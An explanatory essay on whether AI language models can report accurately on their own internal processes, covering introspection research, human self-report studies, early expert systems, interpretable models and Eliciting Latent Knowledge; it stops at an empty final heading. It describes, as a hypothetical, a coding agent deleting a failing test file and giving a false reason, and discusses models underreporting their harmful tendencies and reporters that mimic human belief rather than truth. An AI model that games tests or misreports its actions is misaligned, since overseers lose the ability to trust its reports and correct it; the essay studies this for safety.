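# Whether AI systems can report accurately on their own internal processes, and the transparency that safety requires

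## What it means for an AI system to report on itself

A self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own state, reasons, knowledge or dispositions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such statements whenever a user asks. The statements usually read well, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the models learn to write from large amounts of human text in which many people explain themselves. A self-report may describe what happened inside the system, or it may only resemble what a person would have said in its place.

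In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the computation behind the answer. Their method recovers only a fraction of what the model computes, but the part it recovered does not look like carrying. One path estimated the sum roughly while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9, and the two together gave 95.

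The model's explanation is correct arithmetic, but the researchers had asked how the model itself arrived at 95. The explanation would be true only if the computation behind the answer had gone through those steps, and apparently it did not. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately, without such examples to copy. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve. They proposed that the models add by a procedure on that curve called the Clock algorithm, which an explanation about carrying would also misdescribe.

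### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen.

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

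vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention result + feed-forward result

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance and brings in a mixture of the information in their vectors, weighted by those scores. It cannot draw on later tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately.

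Weights are the numbers that training produces. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. A self-report about what a model is representing right now concerns its activations, whereas one about how it generally behaves concerns the behavior its weights would produce across many inputs.

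A language model produces its output one token at a time. The network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next round. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Many models write out reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text in the same way as any other output, and it becomes part of the input for the answer.

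When a user asks how the model got 95, the network processes the whole conversation, and attention gives it access to the activations at the positions where it worked out the sum. A true account may therefore be possible. But the network can also produce a plausible reply from the visible text alone (a sum, a correct answer and a question about method), and nothing in its design forces it to use the activations from the calculation.

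In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using rewards or a smaller set of chosen examples. A model learns to behave like an assistant largely during fine-tuning, which also shapes much of the way it talks about itself.

To check a self-report, researchers need to examine the model's activations without relying on what the model says. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish false sentences from true ones. They run the model on a few thousand sentences of both kinds, record the activation vector x at one layer for each, and fit coefficients w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for the false sentences and negative for the true ones. Then they test the same w and b on sentences they didn't use for fitting.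 If the probe sorts these correctly, the information is present in the activations in a simple form, but the probe alone can't show whether the network uses it.

### What a report can be about

It is too coarse to ask whether a model "knows itself", because self-reports have several different subjects.

| Subject of the report | A question that elicits it | What would make the answer true |
|---|---|---|
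| A present state | "What are you thinking about as you copy out this sentence?" | The concept named is active in the network at that moment |
| The cause of a past answer | "How did you get 95?" | The steps named are the ones that produced the answer |
| A lasting disposition | "Would you drop a correct answer if I pushed back?" | The model behaves that way when someone tests it |
| The system's own knowledge | "Do you know which sport this person plays?" | The model can, or cannot, answer correctly |

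A model can do well on one row and badly on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which misdescribed how it did addition, declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a person it had no information about, and this refusal had an appropriate cause. Anthropic found a circuit that makes the model decline by default, and a feature for familiar names that suppresses this circuit when the question is about someone like the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model stated that Batkin plays chess. The mechanism also fails without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

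Dispositions are harder to assess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied ordinary behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They measured how often twelve model configurations did such things across nine sets of tests, and asked the models to predict their own rates from a description of each situation. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only +0.04. A strong trait that training has just instilled may be easier to report than the finer pattern of when a model gives way.

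Even among reports on its own behaviour, a model that does well on one kind does not reliably do well on another. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four such tasks. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at predicting a particular word of its own upcoming output (60.4%) and at predicting which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length. But it scored only 42.2%, against 60.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast, at identifying which of five versions of a question had produced a given response of its own.

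### When a report counts as introspection

Accuracy is only part of what people mean by introspection, and philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on the rest. The term is hard to define precisely and even harder to test (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). Much of the recent work on language models uses a definition from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, under which a report must meet all four criteria.

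The report must be accurate. The carrying story fails here, as does a claim to know something that the model cannot in fact produce.

The description must also have grounding, which means that it depends causally on what it describes, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. The statement is correct, but the model makes it because it learned the phrase in training. A network of some other design would presumably say the same if it were fine-tuned on the phrase. Similarly, in the addition case, a model that really did carry the 1 would have learned from the same textbooks as Claude. It might well give the same explanation, word for word, and the explanation would then be true only by luck.

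The criterion of internality requires that the influence run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails this test. A language model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature setting, which looked like introspection on a hidden parameter. Later experiments showed that the answer followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting. Anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. Such inferences are closer to reading one's own text than to introspection, but they can be useful, for instance when a model notices from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules.

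Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that the network represent its state as a state (something like "a thought about love") before or while it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it is more likely to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate, depends on the state, and could not have been inferred from earlier output. But the network may have produced the word without first representing anything about its own state.

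Experiments can check grounding and internality together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which adopts the four criteria, alters the hidden activations but not the visible text, so any effect on the report cannot have come through the text. Lindsey's own method, concept injection, works the same way. The experimenter adds a vector representing a known concept to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

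Metacognitive representation has no comparable test yet. Lindsey does not claim to show it directly, and relies on questions that need an extra step, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a crude alarm could detect such tampering without monitoring the state as such, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passed a threshold. The paper argues for a stricter definition. All four criteria concern what a system can do with information about itself, and none requires consciousness.

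A confabulation is a self-report that sounds plausible but is not based on the process it describes. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who confidently give coherent but false reasons for what they did. These patients believe what they say, so they are not lying. When applied to a language model, the term does not imply that the model believes its report or is trying to deceive anyone.

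A system has privileged access to one of its states if it has information about that state that an observer who sees only its input and behaviour would lack. For example, you know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. It is disputed whether language models have privileged access to any of their states, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

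### How well people do

Human self-reports are the natural standard of comparison, and they are less accurate than most of us would expect. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. Position had a large effect on their choices, and they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

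The two psychologists concluded that people asked why they made a choice report a cause they judge plausible, rather than recalling how they chose. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but position on a table is not.

The experiment has weak points, some of which Nisbett and Wilson raised themselves. Shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and position may have been one cause among several. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* also lists later studies in which people favoured the middle of a row instead of the right. Even so, better quality cannot explain the shoppers' choices, since no pair was better. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are most certain of such explanations when the supposed cause is prominent and plausible, whether or not it had any influence. They offered this as a prediction and did not test it.

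A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant to machines. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They rated her, then stated how much each detail had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, these statements correlated .94 with the real effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11. Other people, who had read only a summary of the details, predicted the effects just as well, reaching .98 for intelligence. Even a highly accurate report is therefore no evidence of introspection if an outsider can match it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed using the term "awareness" only when a person's report is more accurate than an observer's, and tests of privileged access in language models use the same comparison.

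In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted that the 1977 paper was widely cited but that no research programme was continuing its work. They had already extended the idea with an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Most failed to notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

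More recent evidence suggests that the sweeping 1977 conclusion about introspection was too strong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then state how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the true weightings from the choices. Stated and estimated weightings correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Participants also judged their weightings more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. Older studies of this kind probably underestimated what people know about their own choices, because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes by one formula, which only 40% of these participants did.

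Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the process that leads from what they attend to, feel or plan to a judgment, but they did not deny that people know what they are attending to, feeling or planning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly concludes from the human studies that people may be able to report information involved in their thinking without having access to the processes responsible. Language models may likewise have some ability to name an active concept but much less ability to explain how they computed a sum.

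### Why safety researchers care

Tests cover only a small part of the situations that a deployed model will meet, as Blandfort and Pawar point out, and long tasks that involve tools or several parties take a lot of work to stage. A model that reported truthfully on itself would make oversight much easier. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues hope that developers could just ask such a model about its beliefs and goals. A false report can be worse than none because it gives developers a reason to stop looking, and a model can give one without intending to mislead. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey worries about a model in which one part does something dangerous and the other part "doesn't know that's happening". The errors that researchers have measured also tend to be reassuring. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would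 abandon a correct answer under pushback, it answered 0% for every academic subject. Across all the models, predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general.

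## Programmed systems that explain their own decisions

By about 1970, some computer programs could report accurately on their own decisions. Their programmers had designed them to keep a readable record of what they did and to build their explanations from that record.

### SHRDLU's record of goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT in 1968–70, according to his page on the program, *SHRDLU*. A user typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program replied and moved simulated blocks on a screen. In a dialogue that *SHRDLU the Robot* reprints, Winograd told the program to pick up a big red block. A green cube was on top of it, so the simulated arm put the cube on the table first.

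SHRDLU planned such actions by splitting goals into smaller ones. To pick up the block, it had to clear the block's top, which meant moving the cube. It stored each action with the goal it served. If a user asked why it had moved something, the program looked up the goal one level above and stated it in English (for the cube, to clear off the block). Each further "why" moved up another level, until the program answered that the user had asked for it.

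### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, puts its medical knowledge at about 500 rules. Each rule was a piece of executable code, but the format was so regular that other parts of the program could read it and translate it into English. Rule 036 is typical:

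IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked whether each rule's conditions were met. If it had no information about a condition, finding it became a new goal, and MYCIN tried other rules or prompted the doctor for an answer.

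Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape, and other rules have concluded with certainty 0.8 that the organism is anaerobic. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN took the lowest certainty and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

certainty of the conditions = min(1.0, 1.0, 0.8) = 0.8

support for *Bacteroides* = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

When several rules supported the same conclusion, each one closed part of the remaining gap to certainty:

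new total = old total + new support × (1 − old total)

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a consultation in which the doctor had tentatively named *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.3. Three rules then raised the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

While it ran, MYCIN wrote a history tree. Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or which condition had failed. In the *Bacteroides* example, if a doctor asked how the program had identified the organism, it would fill in a fixed template with Rule 036 and the figure 0.48 from the tree. The HOW command moved down the tree. For the oxygen condition, the program would name the rules that had established it, and for the stain, it would print "You said so" and the number of the question.

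Doctors using MYCIN could repeat the command WHY to move up the program's reasoning tree. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN displayed Rule 037, which used the answer to determine the organism's category. When the doctor typed WHY again, it displayed Rule 003, which used the category to determine the organism's identity.

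The tree also let MYCIN explain what it had not done. Asked why it had not considered *Streptococcus*, for example, it could answer that the relevant rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, when it had, MYCIN explained how it had reached that conclusion. Because it took its answer from the tree, it did not defend a choice it had not made, unlike many people in Johansson and Hall's experiment with swapped photographs.

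### Why these reports are accurate

MYCIN reported the same trace that it had executed. If Rule 036 had failed, the tree would have recorded the failure and the explanation would have been different, so the report was grounded by design. The tree also represented the program's goals as goals, which is a simple form of second-order computation.

This guarantee covered the rules and the tree, but not every explanation MYCIN gave the doctor. To explain why it had skipped a rule, the program needed information about how its interpreter (the part that ran the rules) selected them. It could not read the interpreter's code, so programmers wrote this information by hand into separate explanation routines, as Scott and colleagues describe. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, some explanations would have become false.

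Reflection in programming languages offers a way to close this gap. In 3-Lisp, which Brian Cantwell Smith designed in his 1982 doctoral thesis, a running program could obtain the state of its own interpreter as ordinary data, including the expression under evaluation and what remained to be done. It could then inspect or change this state and continue running. Pattie Maes later defined reflective systems by their "causal connection", meaning that a change in either the program or its description of itself changes the other. Many widely used languages support limited forms of reflection. A Python program can list the functions it is currently running and the line it has reached in each, and it prints this list as an error report when it crashes.

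John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, wanted programs to inspect and reason about themselves. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, a paper from the 1990s, he proposed robots that hold their beliefs as sentences in logic and can form further sentences about those beliefs. These robots would keep a journal of what they had believed and done, and observe their own goals and intentions. McCarthy pointed out that having a list of subgoals is not enough if the program can only obey the list and not observe it.

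McCarthy also wanted a robot to recognise what it does not know. Someone asked whether the president is sitting or standing now can answer that they don't know and that thinking harder won't help. A program cannot conclude this from a failed search, because a longer search might succeed. It would have to show that both answers are consistent with all the information it has. McCarthy offered this as a research programme and had no working robot to demonstrate it.

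### What a trace leaves out

An accurate trace can still be a poor explanation. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The program's explanation facility was surprisingly little help to them. One rule, for example, barred prescribing tetracycline to children under eight because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained no representation of that reason, so it could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was sound.

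The trace also didn't show why some conditions were in the rules. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but MYCIN displayed both conditions as if they were the same kind of evidence. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number. The certainty factors were also ambiguous, because many combined the strength of the evidence with a judgment about how important it was to consider the disease.

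Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows," but later decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, supplied some of what was missing. Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He gave an automatic programmer medical facts and general principles of treatment, from which it derived the advice program, and XPLAIN kept the derivation. When a doctor asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, XPLAIN could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so the program reduces the dose when calcium is high. This was the reasoning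 from which the code had been derived, though it could still be wrong if the medical knowledge people had entered was wrong.

### Learned networks and agents

Training a neural network removes the conditions that made these reports accurate.

| | MYCIN | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | About 500 rules, written by people | Often billions of weights, set by training |
| Meaning of a part | Its author chose it in advance | Nobody assigned one |
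| Record of a decision | A tree of goals, rules and answers | Activations, which are lists of numbers |
| Source of an explanation | The tree, through fixed templates | The same next-token process that produces all the model's text |

Researchers can't work out what a neural network's activations mean just by looking at single neurons, because a typical neuron responds to an unpredictable mixture of things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap.

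Many current AI products combine the two kinds of system. An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software connects to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software runs the request and logs it with the time and the result. The log of these steps is as reliable as MYCIN's tree, because the software records the same request it runs.

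Suppose a coding agent deletes a test file after writing that the file is out of date. The log shows that the agent issued the command, when it did so and what the command returned. It also records the stated reason word for word, but that reason is the model's self-report. The model may instead have deleted the file because the test was failing and the remaining tests would pass without it. A developer can use the log to check a claim such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", but not a claim about why the model deleted the file. Even some actions may be missing, since if the agent launches a script, the log may contain only the command that started it.

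### Learned models built to be readable

Some researchers have tried to build systems that learn but have readable parts. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, at least on data whose columns are already meaningful. In her example, a list of three learned rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

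Language is harder, because a single token carries little meaning and the useful concepts have to form inside the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI addressed this by training small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

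The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still perform it with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

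Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence of understanding than a clear diagram. Still, the researchers chose the three circuits they explained in detail because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

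Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely to ever match the leading systems. Many of their parts also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model describe the contexts in which each removal mattered. A description passed only if it was reasonably specific and still accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even the passing descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested a 2026 design by Drori that joins a sparse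 core to an ordinary output layer. It gives up less capability, and 9.6% of its nonzero weights passed.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a cheaper route. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Between the transformer and the output layer, they inserted a module whose values stand for concepts. An automated pipeline had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the module learned to detect them. A second set of "unknown" concepts, without labels, absorbs most of what the labelled ones miss. The score of each candidate token is then an exact sum:

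score = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unknown concepts + remainder

A concept's contribution to a token's score is its activation multiplied by the match between its vector and the token's output vector. If the activation is 0.5 and the match is 4, the concept adds 2 to the score. At most 160 concepts contribute to each score, so a person can list them in order of contribution, much as MYCIN listed the rules behind a diagnosis.

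The sum is exact, but the concept labels may be inaccurate. For example, a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender without making the sum wrong. By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the module accounts for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a prediction, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels. A language model rated how well the words most strongly tied to a concept fitted its label, giving an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

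Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Those models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models on the same data with and without the module. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. The module's share of the parameters also falls as models get larger, from about 89% in a ten-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

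Building a readable language model therefore takes far fewer resources than it did in 2025, but mainly because the less demanding design makes less of the model readable. Gao and colleagues can follow a computation from input to output, but only for a few simple tasks in small models. Steerling-8B breaks down the last step of every prediction, but the transformer that determines which concepts are active is about as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

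Steerling-8B's breakdown comes from software that reads the concept values, just as MYCIN's explanations came from routines that read its tree. If a user asks the model itself why it wrote something, it generates the answer as text, and the design does not ensure that this text agrees with the breakdown.

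## What theory says a trained network could report

A language model can use its earlier activations, although it has no tree of goals like MYCIN's. The software that runs a transformer stores part of what each layer computed at every token position, and attention reads from this store whenever the network processes a new token. The order of the layers limits how much of this earlier computation a later report can use.

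### Which results a later token can use

Information moves between positions by two routes, which Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe roughly as follows:

attention: result of one layer → next layer up, at the same or any later position

output: result of the top layer → one chosen token → bottom of the network, at the next position

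Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Output can carry information back to the first layer, but only one token at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position often holds thousands of numbers.

The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that this restriction exists to make training efficient. Since no layer depends on a higher layer's output at an earlier position, the hardware can process all the tokens of a training text at once, one layer at a time. The restriction seems unnecessary while a model is writing, since every layer has already processed the earlier tokens.

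A toy example is a network with four layers and three tokens. Token 1 is the sum 36 + 59, token 2 is the network's answer, "95", and token 3 is the question "How?". The output at token 3 is the first word of the network's report.

| Computed at token 1 | Where token 3 can first read it | Layers left to use it, including that one |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | Layer 1 | 4 |
| Result of layer 1 | Layer 2 | 3 |
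| Result of layer 2 | Layer 3 | 2 |
| Result of layer 3 | Layer 4 | 1 |
| Result of layer 4 | Nowhere | 0 |

Suppose that at token 1, layer 2 estimates the size of the sum, layer 3 works out the last digit and layer 4 combines the two into 95. The report could depend on the estimate and the digit, but not on the combining step, which affected only the choice of "95". If layer 4 had given 95 a probability of 0.6 and 96 a probability of 0.4, the report could not depend on those probabilities unless a lower layer already contained that information.

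The digit is available only in the last layer, where little processing remains to turn it into an explanation. Results that arrive too late are known to cause errors. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and others on two-step questions, where a model sometimes completed the first step in too late a layer to finish the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

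The network can get around the limit by writing a word about the digit in its report, because that word then enters at the first layer and all four layers can use it. From then on, however, the network is partly working from text that any reader could also use.

A real network has dozens of layers, so the top layer does only a small part of the total work. The architecture therefore does not rule out introspection, although people sometimes argue that it must because information flows only one way within a pass. The experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) relies on the stored activations. The experimenters alter a model's middle layers during one exchange and remove the alteration before asking about it, so the model can detect it only through those activations.

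Keeping a running record is harder. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) trained a standard transformer to track an agent's position through 100 random moves, and it reached 68% accuracy. Each update moves the tracked position up one layer, so the network eventually runs out of layers. A version in which every layer could read a memory of all earlier layers reached 100%. A network keeping a running account of its own processing would presumably hit the same limit unless it wrote the account down.

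Tirosh and colleagues have trained language models of up to a billion parameters with a feedback route of this kind. The network passes each chosen token to the next step along with its probabilities for the 1,024 most likely candidates. In such a model, the near miss of 96 would be available to the next step, but through a channel that is not visible in the text.

### Limits on self-description

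No network could report everything it computes. A network with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,000 numbers produces 640,000 of these numbers for each token, not counting anything computed inside the layers. At 16 bits per number and 17 bits per token, writing them out would take about 600,000 tokens, and the network would produce another 640,000 numbers for each of those tokens.

The input and the weights are a shorter complete description, from which anyone with enough computing power can recompute every activation. This description is exact but explains nothing. A program can also contain its own description, since Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. The simplest examples are quines, which print their own source code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the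 theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, but they find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves. A standard model does not receive its weights as input.

Predicting oneself raises a different problem. As *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) points out, an agent that believes a prediction about its next choice can deliberately do the opposite. The diagonal argument turns this into a proof:

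1. Suppose a program P can take a description of any system and any input, and always predict correctly whether the system will answer yes or no.
2. Build a system D that contains P. When D receives a description of some system, it uses P to predict what that system would answer if given its own description. D then answers the opposite.
3. Give D its own description. If P predicts yes, D answers no. If P predicts no, D answers yes.
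4. P is wrong about D either way, so no such program can exist.

Real systems have limited time, and prediction becomes possible again if a system that hasn't answered by a deadline is counted as answering no. But Lloyd (2013) shows in *A Turing test for free will* that any general method of prediction must then sometimes take longer than the system it predicts. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't be expected to simulate one of its own full passes within a single pass and still have layers left to describe the result.

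The argument rules out only a predictor that must be right about every system, including one built to contradict it. A predictor could still be right most of the time. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he felt he was choosing his lunch freely but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) adds that the argument doesn't prevent one agent from predicting another if the prediction stays secret, for instance in a sealed envelope, until the other has acted. An overseer might therefore predict a model's choice even when the model could not predict it itself.

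A report about the past is safer still, because it cannot change what it describes. By the time a model explains how it got 95, the computation is over. An accurate summary can also be very short. If Claude had said that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, it would have been right about the part of the computation that Anthropic traced, even though it left out nearly every number in the network.

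Even a belief about one's own current beliefs can be accurate if it comes with a probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. It learns its own current probabilities to within a margin that shrinks over time. For the statement "today's probability for this statement is below 0.5", the algorithm's probability settles toward 0.5, because a high probability would make the statement false and a low one would make it true. This guarantee of accuracy covers only the long run. An algorithm can satisfy the definition even if all its beliefs on the 23rd day are nonsense, so the guarantee is little help to someone who needs to trust one particular report.

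### What training rewards

A network's ability to report on its own processes matters little if training does not encourage it to use that ability. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a person has written out a sum and explained that they carried the 1. The penalty is 0.15 bits if the network gives the word "carried" a probability of 0.9, but 6.6 bits if it gives a probability of 0.01 because its own method involved no carrying. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for accurately modelling how people describe their thinking, and penalises it for describing its own method wherever that method differs from what people describe.

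Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of the result. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, including picturing the animals on the savanna and, at the end, reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work.

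Fine-tuning could correct this by rewarding true self-reports, but someone has to know which reports are true. The people who rate a model's answers usually see only text, so they would probably approve of the story about carrying.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied a general form of this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The network may represent the theft in its activations, while a person watching the footage would believe the diamond was safe.

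The developers want to get at this hidden information, so they train a reporter, an additional part that reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- A direct translator finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

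Both reporters give the same answers throughout training, because people were right in every training case. They disagree when the camera shows a false picture, which is when the developers most need the truth.

Training a reporter on harder cases, labelled by experts with better instruments, may only teach it to simulate the experts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring whichever reporter is simpler, but this could select one that imitates a person, because the network's concepts might be so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated. For each remedy they examined, they could describe a possible network that would defeat it.

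That standard is deliberately strict. The argument shows that a good training score could come from either reporter, but not that training usually produces the simulator. A direct translator may often be easier to learn.

The shortage of checkable answers is worse for self-reports. People can find out whether a diamond is in a vault, but hardly anyone knows which steps a network took to add two numbers. Similarly, a linear probe fitted to sentences that people labeled may learn to detect what people believe to be false rather than what is false, and the difference will not show until they are mistaken. Researchers can get reliable labels by creating the internal fact themselves, for example by training a preference into a model or injecting a concept. They need experiments to find out whether a model that reports accurately on these cases also does so on others.

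### Why self-monitoring might be learned anyway

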